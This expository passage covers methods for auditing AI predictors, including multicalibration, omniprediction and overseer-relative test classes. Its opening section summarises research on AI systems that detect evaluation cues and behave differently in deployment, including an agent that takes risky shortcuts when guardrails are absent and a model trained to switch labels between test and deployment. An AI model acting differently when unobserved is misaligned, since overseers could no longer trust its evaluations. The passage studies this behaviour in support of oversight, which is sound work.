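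### Systems that look alike under the tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that a behavioural test suite can only show that a system belongs to a set of systems that look alike under those tests. Outcome indistinguishability has the same limitation. Santos-Grueiro is concerned that an AI may also notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently when those signs are absent.

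The central theorem is that no test within an evaluation can distinguish two systems that behave identically throughout it but differently elsewhere. This is close to true by definition, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't present it as a universal impossibility result. A simulation shows how much such systems can differ outside the evaluation. Two agents cross a grid containing lava, and guardrails are always present during the evaluation. One agent always avoids lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 evaluation runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

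Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to output one label when its instructions signalled an evaluation and another when they signalled deployment. Such a switch is easy to build, but this one depended on the original wording of the signals. The model always chose the intended label with that wording, but did so only 15.9% of the time when the signals were reworded.

A more useful result limits how much an AI's behaviour can differ between testing and ordinary use. If the two are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in natural units, that the AI's surroundings carry about whether it is being tested. The guardrails carry about 0.22 units, which allows a difference of up to 66 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 5 points would require a signal of at most 0.00125 units, less than a hundredth as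 much. An auditor can reduce the signal without seeing any of the AI's code, by drawing test cases from ordinary use and hiding which ones they are.

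## What larger classes cost in labelled cases and computation

An auditor who hides test cases among ordinary ones still has to find the right answer to each test case, and a larger class of tests requires more of these answers. It also requires more computation, because someone must search the class for a test that the AI fails. Checking a predictor that someone else built is a separate task, and it can be harder than building a good predictor from scratch.

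### Why multicalibration needs more cases than calibration

Researchers who count labelled cases usually add up a predictor's errors over all the values it gives. For a group S, the total is

the sum over v of |E[S(x) · V(x) · (v − y)]|,

where S(x) is 1 for cases in the group and 0 for others, and V(x) is 1 for cases given the probability v and 0 for others. The multicalibration error is this total for the worst group. The second AI in the login example predicted 200 faults too many among the 500 login changes it marked 80% and 200 too few among the 500 it marked as safe. Each mistake contributes 200/10,000 = 0.02, so the error for login code is 0.04.

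Calibration without groups takes about 1/ε² labelled cases, because that is enough to estimate the average outcome to within ε, and a predictor that always gives the average is calibrated.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, April 2026) proves that multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in general. That is 8,000 cases at ε = 0.05 and a million at ε = 0.01, whereas 1/ε² would be 400 and 10,000. The original algorithm, from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), needs about 1/ε⁷ cases on the same measure, or 1.28 billion at ε = 0.05.

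The number of labelled cases needed grows as 1/ε², rather than 1/ε³, if the number of groups stays constant as ε shrinks. Three overlapping groups, such as login code, AI-written code and urgent fixes, divide the changes into at most 2³ = 8 cells, according to which groups each change belongs to. An overseer can estimate the fault rate in each cell and use it as the prediction. With k groups there are at most 2^k cells, and this method needs about 2^k/ε² cases. That is fewer than 1/ε³ only while 2^k is below 1/ε, which allows up to four groups at ε = 0.05 and six at ε = 0.01.

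To prove that the higher rate is unavoidable, Collina and colleagues construct a problem with about 1/ε kinds of case, all equally common, whose true probabilities rise like a staircase. A hidden code makes small changes to the heights of the steps. The argument has three stages:

1. A predictor with a small multicalibration error must be close to the true probabilities. Any predicted value v is too high for the kinds of case below some point on the staircase and too low for those above it. A small family of groups can approximate every such split, so errors in the two directions cannot cancel out.
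2. A predictor this accurate gives away the hidden code, because any two of the possible codes produce staircases that differ by about ε on average.
3. Finding the code takes about 1/ε³ cases. There are about 1/ε steps, and detecting a change of about ε in the height of one step takes about 1/ε² cases, just as it takes about 1/ε² flips to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one.

The number of groups in this construction grows only as a power of log(1/ε), so a few well-chosen groups are enough to force the predictor to learn every step separately. Learning each step separately adds the extra factor of 1/ε.

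Predicting several linked quantities takes even more labelled cases. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) study quantities defined in terms of one another, as variance is defined relative to the mean. For k such quantities, the main term in the number of cases needed is 1/ε^(k+2). An AI predicting the mean, variance and skewness of the time to repair a fault would need about 3.2 million cases at ε = 0.05.

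### Why large classes need so many more cases

So far the size of the class has hardly mattered, because it enters only through its logarithm. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth prove that

1/ε³ + log|G|/ε²

labelled cases are enough for a family G of |G| groups, again ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

Both terms come from counting tests. The advantage of a test on n cases is an average, and the chance that this average is off by more than ε falls exponentially with nε². To measure N tests accurately at once, n has to be about log N/ε². Multicalibration turns each group into many tests, because a sum of absolute values equals the largest total that anyone can get by attaching a plus or minus sign to each term. For the second AI, opposite signs for the values 80% and 0% make the two login errors add up to 0.04, while equal signs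 make them cancel. With about 1/ε predicted values, each group has about 2^(1/ε) sign patterns. The logarithm of the total number of tests is therefore roughly log|G| + 1/ε, and dividing by ε² gives the two terms. (A predictor learned from the same cases needs a more careful argument, but the rate is the same.)

Until this result, the best methods at the 1/ε³ rate gave random predictions, so the same code change could get a different score each time. Methods that always gave the same score needed about 1/ε⁶ cases. Fixing the random choices in advance can ruin the calibration. Suppose half of all changes are identical and sound, and the other half are identical and faulty. A predictor scores each sound change 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. It scores each faulty change 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, since a third of the changes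 scored 1/3 are faulty, as are two thirds of those scored 2/3. But if each kind of change permanently gets one of the two scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth avoid this by restricting the scores for frequently seen cases to a narrow range around their observed fault rate.

For the class of all small circuits, the second term takes over. A circuit with s gates is a list of s choices of which earlier signals to combine and how, and each choice has a number of options that grows as a power of s. The logarithm of the number of circuits therefore grows like s log s. It exceeds 1/ε at only about 10 gates for ε = 0.05 and about 30 gates for ε = 0.01. For the 2^10,000 or so circuits of up to 1,000 gates, the natural logarithm is about 6,900. The bounds then give these numbers of cases, with all constants set to 1:

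| Guarantee | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | 400 | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, 1,000 groups | 11,000 | 1.07 million |
| Multicalibration, a million groups | 14,000 | 1.14 million |
| Multicalibration, all circuits of up to 1,000 gates | 2.8 million | 70 million |

Going from a thousand groups to a million adds few labelled cases, but going to circuits multiplies the number needed by more than 60 at ε = 0.01 and by more than 250 at ε = 0.05. If an expert needs ten minutes to decide whether a change is faulty, 11,000 cases take a little under a year of full-time work and 2.8 million take more than 230 years. Meta's automated route has handled only about 331,000 changes in total. The figure for circuits may be too high, since many different circuits compute the same function, but it would have to be far lower for the labelling to be practical. An overseer who cares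 only about particular decisions can often settle for a guarantee that needs fewer labelled cases.

Weakening multicalibration to calibrated multiaccuracy reduces the number of labelled cases needed for short lists of groups, but hardly at all for circuits. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) show in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that the weaker guarantee needs about log|G|/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 cases if predictions may be random. For 1,000 groups at ε = 0.01, that is about 170,000 cases instead of 1.07 million. If predictions must be deterministic, it is about 480,000. Once log|G| reaches 1/ε, log|G|/ε² is the main term for both guarantees, so the weaker one saves few cases.

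### Searching for a failed test

A class can need relatively few labelled cases and still be impossible to search. Suppose an overseer describes each code change by 100 yes-or-no features and wants to test every group that combines some of them, such as "touches login code, is AI-written and is urgent". There are 2^100 groups, or about 10^30. The natural logarithm of that number is only 69, so about 36,000 labelled cases would be enough at ε = 0.05, but no computer could check the groups one by one.

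Theorists often set this difficulty aside by assuming a search oracle, a procedure that takes a list of cases with positive or negative weights and returns the group in the class with the largest total weight. To look for a multiaccuracy error, the overseer gives each case the weight y − p(x). For the AI that gives every change a 10% chance of being faulty, each faulty change gets a weight of 0.9 and each sound one gets −0.1. The login group, with 400 faulty changes and 600 sound ones, then has a total weight of 400 × 0.9 − 600 × 0.1 = 300. Dividing by the 10,000 changes gives the test's advantage of 0.03. Theorists call the procedure an ERM oracle, for empirical risk minimisation, because finding the group with the largest total weight is the same as finding the classifier with the fewest weighted mistakes.

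The correction procedure needs only a reasonably good test, not the best one. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) therefore defines a weak agnostic learner as an algorithm that very probably returns a test whose correlation with the labels is above ε/2 if some test in the class has a correlation above ε. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any rule in the class, and "weak" means that the returned test need not be the best one. With y − p(x) as the label, this is the search for a test that p fails.

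Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any class of groups, learning a multicalibrated predictor is about as hard as weak agnostic learning. Anyone with a weak agnostic learner can use it to correct a predictor until it is multicalibrated. Conversely, if some group is correlated with the labels, a multicalibrated predictor must reflect that correlation, so the predictor can serve as the learner's answer.

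Weak agnostic learning is hard for rich classes, as an example from cryptography shows. A small circuit can easily compute some functions with a secret key, but no known fast algorithm can distinguish their outputs from coin flips without the key. Suppose faults follow such a function and the AI answers 50% every time. The class contains a test with the key built in, which exposes the error. An algorithm that reliably found this test, or any other with a clear advantage, could distinguish the function from coin flips, because no test would have a clear advantage on real coin flips. Under assumptions of this kind, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that the running time must grow at least as |C|^t, where |C| is the number of groups in the class and t is some positive constant. For 2^10,000 circuits, even t = 0.01 would mean 2^100 steps.

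Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) proved in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that checking whether a fixed classifier treats many overlapping groups alike is also equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In the worst case, this check is computationally hard even for simple classes, such as combinations of yes-or-no features, as in the example with 100 of them, and groups defined by a weighted score above some threshold.

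The worst case is a poor guide to ordinary data, though. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a method that learns well on a given dataset can also search for errors there. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search the threshold groups on 18 attributes in a dataset about crime in US communities, and the search worked well enough to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates. An AI system could also do the search.

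If a search of this kind finds a test that the AI seems to fail, the overseer has only that test left to measure, so it can confirm the failure on about 1/ε² fresh cases. At ε = 0.05, that is 400 cases.

### What a search oracle can and cannot save

Even with a perfect search oracle, labelled cases are still needed. To express how many for infinite classes as well as finite ones, researchers replace the logarithm of the class size with the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that the class can split in every possible way. Rules of the form "changes more than k lines" have d = 1, because no such rule picks out the smaller of two changes without the larger. Splitting d cases in every way takes 2^d different tests, so d cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the class size. For circuits of up to 1,000 gates, this means d is at most about 10,000.

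*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns a multicalibrated predictor from about d/ε³ labelled cases and about d/ε⁶ oracle calls. Earlier oracle-based algorithms needed at least 1/ε⁷ cases. But a learner with enough computing power to go through the class needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases, so when d is large, the new algorithm uses up to 1/ε times as many.

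The learner needs more labelled cases because of the sign patterns. Each call to the oracle handles one pattern, and trying all of them would take about 2^(1/ε) calls. Okoroafor instead uses a short fixed list, with fewer than four patterns for each predicted value, taken from a Hadamard matrix (a grid of plus and minus ones whose columns are at right angles to each other). Whatever the errors at the m predicted values, some pattern on the list detects at least 1/√m of their total. To be sure that the total is below ε, the learner has to reduce the error that any listed pattern detects to below ε/√m, which takes m times as many cases. Since m is about 1/ε, the number of cases rises from d/ε² to d/ε³.

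No algorithm can avoid this if it accesses the class only through the oracle and makes a number of calls polynomial in d and 1/ε. Okoroafor proves a matching lower bound for every d from about 1/ε up to any fixed power of 1/ε. In the proof, signs are hidden in the true probabilities of about d/ε cases, and the class contains a few tests that would reveal them, along with an enormous number of random decoys. For any query the learner can make without already knowing the signs, some decoy very probably scores at least as well as the revealing tests, so the oracle can return the decoy. The learner then has to work out the signs from labelled cases, using about 1/ε² of them for each sign.

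If d = 1/ε², for example, a learner that relies on the oracle needs about 1/ε⁵ cases, while one that can go through the class needs about 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.05, d is 400, and the first learner needs 3.2 million cases while the second needs about 170,000. At ε = 0.01, they need 10 billion and about 100 million. The oracle-based method also makes about 26 billion calls at ε = 0.05, so a polynomial number of calls does not guarantee that the method is practical.

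The lower bound is about access, though, and doesn't show that any class with a known description requires this much work. The class in the proof depends on the hidden signs, so a description of it would reveal them. An overseer normally knows how the tests in the class work, and Okoroafor leaves open whether that knowledge could reduce the work without searching the whole class.

### Checking a predictor that someone else built

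An outside auditor usually gets a finished predictor and has to estimate its multicalibration error. The main obstacle is computation, because the auditor has to find the worst combination of a group and a sign pattern, and a predictor with m different values has 2^m sign patterns. About (d + m)/ε² labelled cases are enough, which is no more than learning requires.

Okoroafor proves that computing the multicalibration error can be NP-hard even for classes whose search oracle runs very fast. The proof encodes MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes a predicted value and each link becomes three cases. A sign pattern corresponds to a way of dividing the points, and the best group collects the links that cross between the two sets. Estimating the multicalibration error to within a small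 constant factor would give an almost equally accurate estimate of the maximum number of crossing links, which is also NP-hard to compute.

For the same classes, learning a multicalibrated predictor takes only polynomially many cases and steps. The learner has an advantage over an auditor, who has to take the predictor as it is. If the short list of sign patterns might miss part of the error, the learner can keep reducing the error until even the worst case is acceptable. With the short list, an auditor needs fewer than 4m calls to the oracle, but the estimate may be too low by a factor of √m. For a predictor with 100 values, an estimate of 0.01 could mean a true error of up to 0.2, even if the estimate is otherwise accurate to within 0.01.

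Swap multicalibration is stricter than ordinary multicalibration but easier to check. It allows a different group for each predicted value, so the auditor can find the worst group for each value separately and add up the results. This takes 2m calls to the oracle and about m·d/ε² labelled cases. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low swap error proves that the ordinary error is also low.

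Although the swap error can be up to m times larger than the ordinary error, one of Okoroafor's examples suggests that failing a developer on the stricter check can be fair. In the example, each predicted value covers two equally common kinds of case, with true probabilities 0.25 above and 0.25 below the prediction. Each group in the class separates the two kinds at no more than one predicted value. With 100 predicted values, the ordinary error is 0.0025 and the swap error is 0.25. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the swap error is more informative here.

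An auditor could also ask the developer to round the AI's scores to a few levels. Ten levels give only 2^10 = 1,024 sign patterns, so the auditor can try them all. Rounding each score to the middle of one of ten equal bands moves it by at most 0.05. If the ordinary error was at most 0.01 before rounding, the swap error after rounding is at most 0.15. The check then applies to the rounded scores, so people should use those.

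If the auditor has enough labelled cases, correcting the AI's scores may be easier than grading them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that such a correction can make any predictor multicalibrated while adding at most six times the tolerance to its squared error.

All these options need a good search procedure, except confirming a failure that someone has already found. No known search procedure is guaranteed to work for the class of all small circuits. An auditor who uses that class can produce a failed test to prove that an AI fails, but cannot certify that it passes.

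## Tests drawn from the decisions at stake

An overseer who cannot search every small circuit can pick a class with few enough tests to run them all. A natural choice is to keep only the tests whose failure would change what the overseer does.

Suppose the overseer has to merge or reject each code change. Merging a faulty change leads to five hours of repairs, rejecting a sound one wastes an hour of someone's work, and merging a sound change or rejecting a faulty one wastes no time. If a change has probability v of being faulty, merging it wastes 5v hours on average and rejecting it wastes 1 − v. The overseer should therefore merge when v is below 1/6, or about 17%. Prediction errors affect the decision only when they move a prediction across that threshold.

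### Why matching costs are enough

A rule is any procedure that picks an action for each case. Let L(r) be the average loss of rule r on the real outcomes, and L̃(r) its average loss on outcomes generated from the AI's predictions. The overseer can compute L̃(r) before seeing any real outcomes. Let b be the rule of trusting the predictions, which here means merging whenever p(x) is below 1/6.

Now suppose that L and L̃ differ by at most ε for b and for every rival rule r on some list. Then

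L(b) ≤ L̃(b) + ε ≤ L̃(r) + ε ≤ L(r) + 2ε,

so trusting the AI costs at most 2ε more than the best rule on the list. The middle step holds because the generated outcomes follow the AI's probabilities exactly, and b picks the cheapest action for those probabilities. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, call this their key insight: every predictor is the best possible one in the world that it simulates.

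Comparing the two costs is a test of the same form as those in the regularity lemma. Let D(a) be the cost of action a when the change is faulty minus its cost when the change is sound, which is 5 for merging and −1 for rejecting. Then

L(r) − L̃(r) = E[D(r(x))·(y − p(x))].

The two AIs from the login example show what such tests detect: the flat AI, which gives every change a 10% chance of being faulty, and the erratic AI, which marks half of the login changes 80% and half 0%. The rival rule rejects all login changes and merges everything else. These are the costs in hours per change:

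| AI and rule | Predicted cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat AI, trusting its predictions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flat AI, rejecting all login changes | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Erratic AI, trusting its predictions | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Erratic AI, rejecting all login changes | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The flat AI correctly predicts how many hours trusting it will take, but it overestimates the hours for the rival rule, which would save 1,400 hours over the 10,000 changes. The erratic AI is right about the rival rule but underestimates the hours that following its own advice will take. An overseer has to check both predictions to catch both AIs.

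### Decision calibration and loss outcome indistinguishability

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studies decision rules that choose an action using only the prediction. A loss function measures how bad each action is under each outcome. A predictor is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if the average loss it predicts matches the actual average loss for every loss function in the set, under every rule that is optimal for that or another loss function in the set.

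This guarantees that no rule designed for another loss in the set would do better than the overseer's own, and that the overseer knows in advance how much its decisions will lose on average. The overseer can decide well without the second guarantee. For example, if the AI gives a change a 2% chance of being faulty and the true chance is 12%, merging is right either way, but on average the overseer expects to lose 0.1 hours and actually loses 0.6.

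In practice, recalibration may do more to forecast the losses from decisions than to improve the decisions. Zhao and colleagues took a neural network that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories and imagined a hospital using it to decide whether to treat each patient. The actual loss was generally much higher than the network's predictions implied. After recalibration, the predicted and actual losses almost matched, but the decisions improved only slightly.

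Both guarantees hold on average, so the hospital cannot promise any particular patient a low expected loss. They also don't cover rules that depend on the case itself. The flat AI is calibrated, so it is decision calibrated for every loss.

Loss outcome indistinguishability adds the rules that look at the case. Each test measures how much more a rival rule costs than trusting the predictions:

ℓ(r(x), y) − ℓ(b(x), y),

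where ℓ is the loss. On generated outcomes the average of this difference is never negative. If its average on real outcomes is within ε of that, no rival on the list can beat the AI by more than ε. Gopalan and colleagues split the requirement into two simpler ones. "Decision OI" compares the predicted and real costs of trusting the AI, which the erratic AI fails, and "hypothesis OI" compares the predicted and real costs of each rival rule, which the flat AI fails.

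### One predictor for many losses

Costs change. After a bad outage, the overseer may decide that a faulty merge costs 20 hours instead of five. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that stays close to optimal for a whole family of losses, so the overseer only has to change the cut-off. Formally,

for every loss ℓ in the family and every rule r in the class, E[ℓ(b_ℓ(x), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(r(x), y)] + ε,

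where b_ℓ trusts the predictions and picks the cheapest action under ℓ.

The first constructions of omnipredictors, in 2022, used multicalibration. But calibrated multiaccuracy is enough if the rival rules choose between two actions, as the formula for L(r) − L̃(r) shows. When the overseer trusts the AI, the action depends only on the prediction, so D is a weight attached to each predicted value. Calibration over the whole population makes the total error across those values small, so the weighted error is also small for any bounded costs.

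For a rival rule, D is 5 on the changes that the rule merges and −1 on those it rejects, so the gap between real and predicted loss is five times the AI's error on the first group minus its error on the second. Multiaccuracy over those two groups makes the gap small. Different losses would change the 5 and the 1 but not the groups, so the guarantee would still hold. Neither half of the argument uses calibration within groups, the requirement that makes multicalibration harder to achieve.

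The correction procedure needs only a small change to produce such a predictor. The changed procedure alternates between correcting a failed group test and recalibrating all the predictions. Both steps reduce the squared error, so recalibrating hardly increases the number of searches for a failed test. Gopalan and colleagues compare bounds on the number of searches. If the tests found have a correlation of at least 0.1, the bounds, ignoring constants, are about 100 searches for calibrated multiaccuracy and a million for multicalibration at a tolerance of 0.1. Dwork and Tankala accordingly describe calibrated multiaccuracy as a way to strengthen the regularity lemma with minimal overhead.

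### How many labelled cases omniprediction needs

Even calibration over the whole population is more than omniprediction requires. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, replace it with one test per cut-off θ:

|E[sgn(θ − p(x))·(y − p(x))]| ≤ ε,

where sgn is 1 for predictions below the cut-off and −1 for those above it. They prove that if every such test passes, the predicted cost of trusting the AI is within 2ε of the real cost for every loss with values between −1 and 1.

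With this change, omniprediction takes about d/ε² labelled cases, where d measures the complexity of the rules combined with the losses. Minimising a single loss known in advance takes about as many, so covering the whole family requires almost no extra cases. An earlier method needed about 1/ε¹⁰. For 1,000 rival rules, with constants set to 1, the new rate gives 2,800 cases at ε = 0.05 and 69,000 at ε = 0.01, compared with 11,000 and 1.07 million for multicalibration.

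As with calibrated multiaccuracy, the saving mostly disappears for large classes, even if the learner can go through the whole class. For a learner that relies on a search oracle, the efficient omniprediction algorithm of Okoroafor and colleagues needs about d/ε⁴ samples in the worst case. Okoroafor later achieved multicalibration with d/ε³, so omniprediction, though a weaker goal, doesn't yet save any data for learners of this kind.

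The tolerance is also a fraction of the largest cost, so small values of ε are hard to avoid. In the code example the largest cost is five hours, so ε = 0.05 allows a gap of 0.25 hours per change, and the flat AI would pass with its gap of 0.18 hours. It fails at ε = 0.01, but the overseer then needs 69,000 labelled cases. If a faulty merge could raise the largest cost to 500 hours, testing to the same 0.05-hour limit would take 10,000 times as many cases.

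Checking a finished AI is much easier with this class than with small circuits. An overseer with one set of costs and 1,000 rival rules has 1,001 tests to run and needs no search procedure. If the AI passes them all by a clear margin on enough fresh cases, the overseer can certify that it passes.

### Low-degree multicalibration

An overseer may want some protection against erratic predictions within groups without paying for full multicalibration. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, propose a series of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. For yes-or-no outcomes, degree k requires that

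for every group S in the family and every j from 0 to k − 1, |E[S(x)·p(x)^j·(y − p(x))]| ≤ α.

Degree 1 is multiaccuracy. Degree 2 adds one test per group, which weights each error by the prediction. The erratic AI has zero multiaccuracy error for login code, but it predicts 200 too many faults among the login changes it marks 80%, so its degree-2 error is 0.8 × 200/10,000 = 0.016.

That one extra test rules out overconfidence within a group. Write g(x) for the true probability and suppose the degree-2 error is exactly zero. Averaging over the group,

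E[p²] = E[p·g] ≤ √(E[p²]·E[g²]),

where the inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It follows that E[p²] ≤ E[g²]. The averages of p and g over the group also match, so the predictions cannot vary more than the true probabilities do. If all login changes really have a 40% chance of being faulty, the AI has to give them all 40%.

Passing at degree 2 doesn't guarantee good merge-or-reject decisions, though. Suppose an AI rates a third of all changes 10% likely to be faulty, a third 20% and a third 30%, and the true fault rates are 20%, 0% and 40%. The errors of +10, −20 and +10 percentage points cancel, with or without weighting by the predictions, so the AI passes at degree 2 over the whole population. An overseer who trusts it merges the changes rated 10% and rejects the rest, which loses 0.87 hours per change. Merging only the changes rated 20% would lose 0.47. Because the overseer's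 decision switches at a sharp cut-off, the tests need a sharp cut-off too, and low-degree polynomials are too smooth to provide one.

The main attraction of low-degree multicalibration is that it needs fewer labelled cases than full multicalibration when there are many possible outcomes. In the 2022 bounds, the number of cases it needs grows as 1/α⁴ however many outcomes there are, while for full multicalibration the exponent grows with the number of outcomes. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* improved the low-degree bound, so that the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

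### Written answers and other rich outcomes

Many of the outcomes an overseer wants to check have more than two possible values, such as the time a repair takes or the answer an expert would write to a question. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends outcome indistinguishability to such cases. The most demanding version requires the AI to supply a full probability distribution over outcomes for each case. The overseer can then generate outcomes from that distribution and compare them with the real ones.

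Assuming a convenient shape for the distribution can make the guarantee impossible to meet. If the AI has to describe repair times by a normal distribution with a mean of two hours and a standard deviation of two hours, about 16% of the generated times are negative, so a test for negative times can always distinguish the distribution from real repair times. The AI can instead predict only some statistics, such as the mean and the variance, and the overseer can restrict the class to tests that depend on the outcome only through those statistics. This suits an overseer whose decision depends only on those statistics.

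Full distributions quickly become unmanageable. The multicalibration theorem sorts cases into pieces such that, within each piece, small tests cannot tell real outcomes from ones drawn at random at the piece's overall rates. For outcomes of ℓ bits, Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, give the number of pieces as about

(1/ε)^(2^ℓ − 1).

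A distribution over 2^ℓ outcomes has 2^ℓ − 1 free probabilities, and each can take about 1/ε rounded values. With ε = 0.1 and constants set to 1, this gives 10 pieces for a yes-or-no outcome, 1,000 for two bits, 10 million for three bits, and 10^255 for a single eight-bit character of text.

Hu and Vadhan prove that growth of this kind is unavoidable for multicalibration. It is unavoidable even for calibrated multiaccuracy, the condition that works so well for yes-or-no outcomes, and even when the class contains only one very simple test.

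Weight-restricted calibration avoids the problem by checking only a chosen list of weighted errors. Each comes from a convex function of the predicted distribution, and the function's slope gives the weight on each outcome. For example, if the function is the probability of the most likely answer, its slope is 1 for the AI's top answer and 0 for the others, so the constraint is that the top answer must be right as often, on average, as the AI predicts. Combined with multiaccuracy, such constraints produce a single predictor that does about as well as any smaller one by every measure on the list.

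If the weights on the list are easy to compute, the predictor's size grows only polynomially in the number of outcomes, 2^ℓ. That is manageable for one character, which has 256 possible values, but a 100-character answer has 2^800. Weight-restricted calibration therefore removes only one of the two exponentials.

Limiting the number of actions also helps. Zhao and colleagues show that with K actions and C outcomes, a number of labelled cases polynomial in K, C and 1/ε is enough to check or achieve decision calibration. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. For long answers, the overseer's best option is usually to reduce each one to what the decision depends on, such as whether an expert would accept it. The AI then predicts a yes-or-no verdict, and the guarantees that are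 easier to achieve apply again. But no test can then detect an error in the text that doesn't affect the verdict.

### Decisions nobody foresaw

A class built from known decisions is weakest when the overseer faces a new one. Suppose the overseer can now send a change to a security specialist, which takes half an hour whether or not the change is faulty. This option loses the least time on average when the predicted probability of a fault is between 10% and 50%, but a class built for choosing between merging and rejecting at a cut-off of 1/6 has no test at 10% or 50%.

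The reply is to include a broad family of losses from the start, which works well when the losses or actions change. Okoroafor and colleagues use tests at every cut-off, so their tests already cover the specialist, and the overseer can rely on the new policy's predicted loss without labelling more cases. Their results on rival rules cover, among others, all bounded convex losses and all bounded losses that change gradually with the action.

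The class has to be larger when the rival rules can choose among many actions. If a rule assigns each change some number of hours of review, the class has to include groups such as the changes assigned more than two hours. Searching those groups can be much harder than searching the rules. The losses used in linear and logistic regression are an exception, since multiaccuracy over the original rules is enough for them.

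A broad family of losses still leaves out costs that depend on the case as well as the action and the outcome. Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 login changes and 1,000 other code changes, and in each group it gives half the changes a 60% chance of being faulty and the other half a 20% chance. Among the login changes, 40% are faulty at either estimate. Among the others, 80% of those rated 60% are faulty and none of those rated 20% are. The AI is calibrated overall, and its average estimate for each group matches that group's fault rate.

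Now the overseer is responsible only for login code, where a faulty merge and a needless rejection each waste an hour. Trusting the AI means rejecting the changes marked 60% and merging those marked 20%. The predicted loss is 0.3 hours per login change, but the real loss is 0.5, and merging every login change would have lost only 0.4. Multicalibration over login code would have prevented this, which is a good reason to require calibration within a few groups that might later need their own decisions. Okoroafor also cites a 2025 construction of "panpredictors", which work for any later task and any loss, using about 1/ε³ labelled cases, or 1/ε² if predictions may be random.

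The guarantee also covers only comparisons between the AI and the rules in the class. If every rule ignores at least one feature, an AI that always answers 50% on the odd-count pattern can pass the tests for every loss in the family.

Whatever family of losses is chosen, the tests cover only outcomes that were recorded. If the labels record only whether a change caused a fault within 60 days, the tests give no assurance about a later decision that depends on whether the change leaks customer data. The overseer would have to label the cases again for leaks, which it can do only if it can recognise one.

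## The overseer's own abilities as the class

An overseer W that can't foresee every decision or search every small circuit can build the class from its own abilities. The relative class for W contains every circuit that has at most s gates and can call W up to q times. In each call, the circuit sends W a question about the case, and W's answer feeds into the remaining gates.

One such test shows W a code change, asks whether it looks faulty, and outputs yes if W thinks so and the change really is faulty. Dwork and colleagues define tests with query access in a similar way, except that their circuits call the predictor and these call the overseer. (A rival AI could take W's place, or an AI could help W answer.)

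### Why W's abilities are a natural limit

The argument for this class starts from W's ability to run any test in it, since each test consists of questions W can answer and a little logic. But W may be able to run each test and still be unable to run them all. Suppose W has a list of 50 yes-or-no questions about a code change, and a test may pick out any pattern of answers to three of them. These tests define 156,800 groups, and multicalibration over them takes about 13,000 labelled cases at ε = 0.05, with constants set to 1. W has to answer all 50 questions about each case, or about 640,000 questions in total. An AI model could do this cheaply, but a person who takes a minute per answer would need more than five years of full-time work.

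The tests also cover things W can notice. If W can recognise sloppy code, and sloppy changes fail more often, an AI that ignores sloppiness will fail a test in the class, provided the effect is larger than the tolerance.

Using W's relative class avoids having to guess how many gates W's judgement is worth, though someone still has to choose s and q. If W is an AI with N gates, the relative class lies inside the class of all circuits with s + qN gates but is far smaller. It contains only as many tests as there are ways to wire up the calls, so the number of labelled cases needed depends on s and not on N. If s is large, the class includes all ordinary circuits of that size and becomes just as hard to search, so it makes sense to keep s just large enough to combine a few of W's answers.

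General advice that W gives before seeing the case adds little to the number of labelled cases needed, because a test can store the advice. Allowing t bits of advice multiplies the number of tests in a fixed list by at most 2^t, so 20 bits add about 5,500 labelled cases at ε = 0.05.

### A weaker AI and a person

A weaker AI, W, with fixed settings always gives the same answer to the same input, and a developer can build it into the predictor. The correction procedure then works as it does for ordinary circuits, and the corrected predictor calls W whenever it judges a case.

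The definition needs only a person's answers, so it doesn't matter that a person has no code to inspect. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that a computation can query. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that earlier methods for checking the claims of a single powerful AI do not carry over when the computation can consult human judgement. The correction procedure avoids this problem because it runs the tests without looking inside them.

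Relying on people causes practical difficulties. Their answers vary, but asking several people helps. If three reviewers are each independently wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. Correcting the AI after it fails a test is harder, because the corrected predictor needs the person's answer for every new case, unless the AI can learn to predict that answer.

A person may also know things that are not in the file, perhaps from talking to the programmer. No predictor given only the file is guaranteed to pass tests that use such knowledge, so a failed test may mean that the AI lacks information rather than that it reasons badly.

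### What passing means depends on the reference outcomes

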